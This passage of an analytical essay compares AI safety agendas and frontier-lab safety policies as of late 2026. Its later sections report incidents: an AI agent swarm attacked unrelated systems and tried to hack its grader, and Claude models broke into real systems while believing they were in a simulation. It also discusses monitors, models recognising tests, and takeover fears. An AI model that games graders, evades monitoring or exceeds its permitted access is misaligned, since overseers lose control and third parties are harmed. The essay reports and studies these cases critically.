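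LawZero faces a small version of the same problem. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons". LawZero's board is supposed to help decide whom to work with and how to share the research, so that the research doesn't become a tool of domination. But the board can't control a method once somebody else has copied it.

### The objections from delay and cost

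Critics worry that Scientist AI will arrive too late. Frontier companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars between them and releasing new models quickly. LawZero's funding is tiny by comparison, even with the pledge from Canada and Germany. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a laboratory that restricts its AI may also stay permanently behind those that don't.

Bengio replies that the method needn't cost much more than ordinary training. It uses the same kinds of neural network and the same raw text, and changes only the training objective and how developers present the data. LawZero could also use other people's improvements in memory and efficiency. It would need hundreds of millions of dollars for a proof of concept. He hopes others will then supply the billions required for a full-scale model.

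Bengio also wants the programme to give an "anytime answer", meaning that it should produce something useful whenever time runs out. A guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing model could come first, followed by stronger versions. This order is sensible, but it weakens the case for the guarantee, because the theorem doesn't cover the version most likely to be ready in time. Bengio admits that the safe agent might take "more years than months".

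Wiblin also presented the case for working on ordinary models instead. If careful patching could reduce the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, it would be worth four times as much as a new method that reduced the remaining 10% to zero. Bengio answered that people should do both, since Scientist AI would cost a fraction of what companies already spend. He considers even a 1% chance of extinction unacceptable, so he thinks an approach with good theoretical support is worth trying even if it may fail.

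That is a good reason to fund the research, but not to expect it to finish on time, so governments can't treat it as a substitute for regulation. Companies may not adopt the resulting method even if it works. Bengio said they were so focused on small improvements to their current methods that attention was scarcer than money. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the race might have more reason to gamble on a different method, but neither he nor Bengio named such a company.

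### The policies behind cognitive emulation

Conjecture founders Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour have argued for stopping the race to build AGI rather than trying to win it. *The Compendium* (2024), which they wrote with Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi, argues that the race could lead to human extinction, that existing technical and political efforts are far from adequate, and that ordinary citizens should put pressure on those responsible.

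*A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes national laws to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then international institutions to keep those laws from collapsing under rivalry between states. During those 20 years, scientists would try to develop powerful AI that people could control. ControlAI published the proposal, and its founder, Miotti, wrote it with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. It isn't a statement of Conjecture's policy, since neither Leahy nor Alfour wrote it, though Leahy now works for ControlAI.

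Its rules would also forbid "unbounded" AI, meaning systems whose capabilities developers can't reliably predict. This would remove cognitive emulation's disadvantage against faster methods. But a regulator would need a test of boundedness, and Conjecture hasn't published one. Without one, the law would either ban useful systems that were safe or let companies declare their own systems bounded.

In ARIA's model, a twenty-year agreement would hold by itself only if the permitted systems earned at least about 23% of what unconstrained AI would earn. If they earned 5%, each player would gain about 0.11 by breaking the agreement. Governments could remove this incentive with a penalty of at least 0.11 for breaking it, or 0.22 if inspectors caught only half of all violations. A ban therefore depends less on goodwill and more on inspection and enforcement than ARIA's original plan did.

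### The position in December 2026

No US law yet meets any of these needs. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in ways that matter to the agendas:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
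- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. This is the closest to Bengio's proposal that developers should have to satisfy independent scientists.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended harm. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

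Release approval would do little about a dangerous model that a company used only internally. A separate bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is much closer to *A Narrow Path*. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but strong legislation would still need President Trump's signature, as Transformer notes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026).

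China is also planning legislation. Its economic planning agency said in November that it would speed up work on AI laws and set safety standards for a system's whole life cycle, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month an essay in the Communist Party journal Qiushi, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. If leaders in both countries came to believe this, an agreement would become easier, because the results of ARIA's model depend heavily on beliefs about accidents. But separate national laws wouldn't let either country check whether the other was complying.

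Some companies have asked for regulation. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes a June essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed testing powerful models independently and letting governments block those with unacceptable risks, including loss of control and automated research that could speed up other dangers.

In November, Amodei announced voluntary limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. ARIA's most hopeful case requires both players to wait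 ten years. A company that waited that long alone would have an expected payoff of 0.08, compared with 0.51 for its rival.

### What would be useful without an agreement

Verified software needs the least cooperation. A water company that installs a verified firewall is protected from certain attacks even if its competitors don't install one and the attackers use unconstrained AI. The company receives much of the benefit it pays for, so it has a reason to act alone. This makes ARIA's new direction much less vulnerable to political failure than its 2024 plan. A certified controller for a power grid would also be useful to the grid's operator, though nobody has yet shown that one can outperform ordinary controllers.

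A guardrail could be useful to a single developer too. Bengio expects the earliest customers to be in fields such as banking, where an unreliable agent could do serious damage. The developer would have to pay for extra computing power and accept that the guardrail sometimes blocks useful actions, but it could sell a more reliable product. The public would benefit most if the developers with the most dangerous systems adopted it. Among the 20 developers described earlier, a guardrail that halved the last developer's risk would reduce the overall chance of a catastrophe from 5.2% to 2.7%, a far larger reduction than the other nineteen could achieve by making their systems perfect.

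Cognitive emulation could have a similar use if it produced a working system. For example, a hospital might choose software with predictable limits for its billing office, regardless of what the frontier laboratories were doing.

None of these uses would make it safe for everyone to wait, because a country or company that adopts one alone is still exposed to whatever its competitors build.

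## How the criteria compare with those of frontier laboratories

None of the agendas can make competitors wait, so the first AI systems far more capable than people may well be built with the frontier laboratories' usual methods. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published conditions for building more dangerous models. They define dangerous capabilities in some detail, but mostly rely on their own judgement to decide whether a model with those capabilities is safe enough.

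### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* describes an end state in which "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", meaning that people can develop and deploy powerful AI "without severe, irreversible harms". The definition sets no threshold for how powerful the AI must be or how low the chance of harm must be.

The criterion the company uses in practice is in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. For each of several threats, a developer should make a "strong argument" that catastrophe won't follow. If people rely heavily on an AI system and give it access to sensitive assets, the developer has to argue that the system won't commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, the argument also has to cover users backed by powerful states, people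 who steal the model, and the developer's own staff, including its chief executive.

This covers far more than Scientist AI's theorem, which leaves out misuse and harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes that a Predictor makes for lack of data or compute. But Anthropic doesn't define what makes an argument strong, explaining that it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It accepts that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge every developer's arguments by the same standard.

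Anthropic also recommends the strong argument to the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following" that recommendation alone. It promises to delay its work in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will wait until it can make the strong argument. If all its competitors with such models can make strong arguments, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a close rival is careless. Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

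Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, lists the loss of this commitment among the company's failings. Amodei replied that the change was necessary for flexibility, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic can still choose to pause, and Amodei writes that it would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

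### Numbers that mark danger

Anthropic's early policies contained more numbers. They specified some tests in advance and required a sixfold margin, so that developers could scale a model up considerably before it became dangerous. Anthropic dropped both requirements in October 2024. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or set off false alarms, and that evaluation science wasn't mature enough for it to determine how large the margin should be. By February 2026, Anthropic found it hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) wrote that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

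The threshold for automated research is still numerical. Anthropic will consider a model to have crossed it if AI could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the rate of progress. For example, if more computing power and better algorithms together normally increase effective scale ninefold each year, doubling the rate would mean making two years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold increase.

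Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. The July revision deals with a case in which AI speeds up research while other sources of progress slow down. Suppose the yearly increase would have fallen from ninefold to threefold without AI, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has doubled the rate from what it would otherwise have been, but progress is no faster than before, so the model hasn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

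Crossing this threshold shows that a model is dangerous and staying below it is reassuring, but the threshold doesn't help determine whether a model above it is safe. ARIA's sample specification instead applies its limit of 1 in 10,000 to the harm that remains after the safeguards are in place.

### Goals with dates and tests

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, some of which are much easier to check. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal method that would find jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the original test as a report on whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's.

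By October Anthropic had built an automated system and compared it with the bounty on eight questions and three generations of filters for biological weapons. Anthropic reports that the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of question and filter, and took a day or two where people had taken weeks or months. The result is impressive, but 24 successes, even if independent, would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 12% on similar questions. Anthropic also judged its own result. More importantly, the goal measures how good the attackers are. A better attacker finds more holes, which helps Anthropic close them but doesn't establish how many are left.

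Anthropic was less successful with its alignment goal. It had planned to check its training against its constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. It looked for conflicts in a representative sample of training data and rewards, but stopped doing so routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. This might mean that the data was clean or that the process was insensitive. Planting faults in the data would help show which. Anthropic also tested its alignment arguments on models that it had deliberately made faulty, though less extensively than it had intended.

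In October Anthropic retired the goal while it considers "which goals are most effective for alignment". Until it sets another, the roadmap's only definite alignment commitment is to publish the current constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on it. Anthropic thinks AI could automate top research teams as soon as early 2027, but alignment, the part of its plan most relevant to superhuman AI, currently has the goal that is hardest to check.

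### The pacing proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities. Under his proposal, companies would take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models", and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Nobody can measure "adequate", but the second condition would shift the checking from the companies to outsiders. Amodei concedes that even in reports hundreds of pages long, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

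Anthropic has since given a team from METR access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto publication. This arrangement is much better than giving evaluators a finished model just before its release. But the evaluators still have to judge an argument, because the policy gives them no threshold to apply.

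In November Amodei added a speed limit to the list of what legislation should contain, to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. Anthropic has promised to publish a proposal on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, or to explain why it won't. It has also begun to report measurements of that pace. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A speed limit based on such measurements could be fairly easy to check. But it would be a criterion for having time to make AI safe, so a company could keep to the limit and still produce an unsafe model.

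Anthropic can also act without a numerical threshold. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This counts in favour of judgement, because a company that followed only fixed thresholds might have continued releasing models. But "keep up" gives outsiders little basis for judging whether Anthropic later resumes too soon.

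### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's most detailed plan is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues. They consider AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. Developers would first try to train an aligned model, using AI to help people judge answers they couldn't judge alone. Monitoring and access controls would then limit harm "even if the model is misaligned". Developers would combine the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

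Shah and colleagues accept that people will find it harder to supervise AI as it becomes more capable than they are, and expect AI to do more of the supervising. They don't specify how accurate this supervision must be, so their plan has no success criterion for superhuman systems. They present the plan as an approach with many open research problems.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework governs the company's releases. In September 2025 Google DeepMind said that once a model reaches a critical capability level, the company reviews a safety case before any external launch to show that the risks are at "manageable levels". The February 2025 version of the framework proposed monitoring the written reasoning of models that might deceive people. It left to future research the safeguards for models that can scheme without their monitors noticing.

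The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The framework gives numbers for the size of the harm but not for its acceptable probability. Models with "High" capability need these safeguards before deployment, and models with "Critical" capability also need them during development.

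OpenAI classes a model as Critical for AI self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI hadn't specified adequate safeguards for this level, and promised to halt development at that point until it had. This is a stopping rule rather than a standard of safety, but it is more definite than anything in Anthropic's current policy. OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

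### The five questions applied

The table applies the earlier questions about checkability to each criterion.

| Criterion | Does it name a property and a threshold? | Is there a pass-or-fail procedure? | Can evidence confirm it? | Can outsiders check it in time? | What still rests on assumptions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: a "strong argument" | Partly. It describes the harms but not how strong the argument must be. | No. The chief executive and one other officer decide. | No. Incidents can refute the argument, but clean tests can't prove it. | Partly. METR has staff inside, but they have no threshold to apply. | Most of it, including that tests and monitors would reveal hidden aims. |
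| Google DeepMind: "manageable" risk | Partly. It describes capability levels but gives no level of risk. | No. The company reviews its own safety cases. | No. Tests sample only some uses and attacks. | Partly. Outsiders can test models but don't decide on the safety case. | Most of it, including that abilities grow without large jumps. |
| OpenAI: safeguards "sufficiently minimize" harm | Partly. It gives the size of severe harm but not a permitted probability. | No. The company's leaders judge the safeguards. | No. A successful attack refutes it, but failed attacks don't prove it. | Partly. Some assessors work on site, within an agreed scope. | Most of it, including that tests reveal what a model can do. |
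| Cognitive emulation: boundedness | Partly. It names known limits on capability but no threshold. | No. The substitution test has no pass mark. | No. One unexpected ability refutes a limit, but their absence doesn't prove it. | No. Conjecture has kept most of the method secret. | Almost all of it, including that bounded parts make a bounded whole. |
| Safeguarded AI, 2024: a certified controller | Yes. It limits the probability of a specified harm. | Yes. A small program checks the certificate. | Yes, within the world model, because a proof covers every case. | Yes, if the developer shares the model and specification. | A good deal, mainly that the world model and specification leave out nothing important. |
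| Safeguarded AI, 2026: verified software | Yes for one component, but "credible proof points" sets no threshold for the programme. | Yes for the component, since a program checks the proof. | Yes for the proved property, on every input. | Yes. Teams have to publish their specifications and proofs. | Little for the component, but it makes no claim about when superhuman AI is safe. |
| Scientist AI, in the limit | Yes. It limits the increase in the odds of a specified harm. | No. Nobody can train a Predictor with unlimited compute. | No. A proof can confirm what follows, but no experiment reaches the limit. | Partly. Anyone can check the proof, but there is no such system to check. | A good deal, including that training converges and the guardrail is adequate. |
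| Scientist AI, with finite compute | Yes. It limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. | No. Nobody can calculate the two factors in the limit. | No. Finding many dangerous Predictors refutes it, but finding none proves little. | Not yet. Outsiders would need many costly training runs. | Most of it, namely that both factors are small enough. |

### Whether the alternative agendas are more checkable

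Safeguarded AI does best in the table, in both versions. If a certificate supports a limit of 2 in 10,000 and the specification requires 1 in 10,000, the controller fails, whatever its developer thinks of it. Anyone with the files can repeat the check, which is not possible when the test is an executive's judgement that an argument is strong.

The table also gives reason not to treat the agendas as a group. Cognitive emulation does worse than the laboratories, because they publish tests and give some outsiders access. Scientist AI has exact definitions but no procedure for applying them to a large model. While nobody can calculate *R*_shell or *C*_bad, any number LawZero put on the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be a judgement, as is Anthropic's description of severe hidden misalignment as "very unlikely". The number would look more scientific, but its one advantage would be that repeated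 training runs could clearly count against it, whereas people could argue for a long time about how many incidents are compatible with "very unlikely".

Laboratories also list their assumptions, so listing them is a smaller advantage than it seems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misalignment into eight main claims and then describes how they might be wrong. A reader who accepts the assumptions of a proof certificate has to accept its conclusion, because the conclusion follows by deduction, whereas Anthropic's readers have to weigh the claims against each other.

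This weighing is difficult because the result depends on how independent the lines of evidence are. Anthropic supports its claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, its knowledge of how it trained the current models, and its assessment of how they behave. Each on its own makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose the probability of such misalignment starts at 50% and each line of evidence divides the odds by three. If the four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. If they share a weakness and together count as a single line, the probability falls only to 25%.

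It is quite possible that the evidence from earlier models and the current assessment share a weakness. Good experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them, which depends on the same kinds of test as the current assessment. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Readers of its report can see this problem, but they can't calculate how much it matters from the words "somewhat unlikely".

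The laboratories have one clear advantage in that their systems exist. Anthropic could compare its attack system with human attackers because it had filters to attack. Nobody can run a similar test on a cognitive emulation, a full-scale Predictor or a certified controller for a national grid.

For both the laboratories and the alternative agendas, the criteria that are easiest to check are also the least informative about superhuman AI. Anthropic can show that it finds jailbreaks faster than the public, and ARIA's teams can show that a piece of software has a certain property. Neither result comes close to showing that people can safely release an AI far more capable than themselves. Anthropic's criteria for that question depend on judgement, and LawZero's depend on unknown quantities. ARIA's 2024 thesis also addressed it, but relied on an "acceptable" level of risk that it never defined.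 The alternative agendas are therefore more checkable where they use proofs about well-understood components, but not in general. Laboratories can use such proofs as easily as anyone else.

### Proofs about ideal systems and tests of real ones

The laboratories' best reply is that people learn more from real AI systems than from theorems about ideal ones. OpenAI argued in 2025 that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when studying AI models to learn about alignment was like trying to understand human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". But he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

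Events in 2026 support this up to a point. In an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the grader scoring its work. Theorists had predicted for years that AI systems might seek power or cheat, but no theorem predicted this swarm's behaviour. Developers can now study the records for the cause and test whether a change in training removes it.

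The same incident shows that ordinary training guarantees little, since nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, learning from failures will work only while the failures remain small.

Another difficulty is that a model's belief about being tested can distort the evidence in either direction. Most discussion of this problem concerns models that behave well because they think people are watching, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and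 caused real harm because they thought that nothing was at stake.

People also disagreed about what these incidents meant. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", according to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces. In its published assessment, however, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. Evidence from real systems is more useful when someone has already said what it would refute. If Anthropic had said beforehand what would count as a failure, there would have been less room for two interpretations.

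Other evidence from 2026 on whether tests predict behaviour is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen's models behaved worse in tests than in use, whereas the model that peralice studied behaved better when it knew about the test. Because the errors don't all go the same way, developers can't simply correct for them and need separate evidence about each new model.

A proof and a set of tests can give similar overall limits on risk if their assumptions are equally doubtful. Suppose that a proof limits the risk of failure to one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the world model omits something important. If we know nothing about the risk in that case, the overall limit is just over 5%. Now suppose that 3,000 tests without a failure limit the risk to about 1 in 1,000, but there is a 5% chance that the model behaves quite differently outside tests. The overall limit is then about 5.1%. The proof's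 own limit is 1,000 times lower than the tests', but nearly all of each overall limit comes from the 5% chance that an assumption is wrong.

The better evidence is therefore the kind whose assumptions people can check more easily. For encryption software, a proof is better, because engineers can examine its small world model. For an AI that writes to millions of people, tests and monitoring are better, because nobody has an adequate world model of those people. For a Predictor, the choice between proof and tests hardly arises yet, because the theorem's premises are about what training does to real networks. LawZero will need experiments to support those premises, and will then face many of the same problems as the laboratories.

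Superhuman AI is the hardest case for tests because developers have to apply what they learn from one system to a more capable one. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities won't make large, sudden jumps, which would give developers time to learn at each stage. The laboratories' approach is reasonable if that assumption holds and they stop when the evidence turns bad. If capabilities do jump, studying today's models may reveal little about superhuman ones. Anthropic's risk report lists sudden changes with scale among its limitations. A proof about software has an advantage here because it holds however intelligent the attacker is.

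### What independent reviewers think

Outside reviewers have been more critical of the laboratories' plans than of their current models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an expert panel's grades for seven companies in its July 2025 AI Safety Index. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at or above human level. The institute was among LawZero's early donors, so it isn't neutral between the approaches, and the grades are older than Anthropic's current policy. But the low marks are consistent with the three companies' plans, none of which includes a success criterion for superhuman systems.

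Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, makes a similar argument in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems. But he objects that Anthropic's strategy assumes careful operations and moderate caution will also be enough for superintelligence, which Amodei asserts without arguing for it.

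Reviews of individual risk reports are more favourable but less complete. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic in the public interest, can request an external review of any report. It hadn't done so for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The policy requires such a review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits information readers need to judge the risk.

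METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. Mowshowitz reports that METR questioned the methodology of one but agreed that the risk was low. Both judgments can be right, because there are other reasons to think that current models can't yet cause a catastrophe, such as their limited capabilities. Those reasons will weaken as the models improve, and the conclusion will then depend much more on the methodology.
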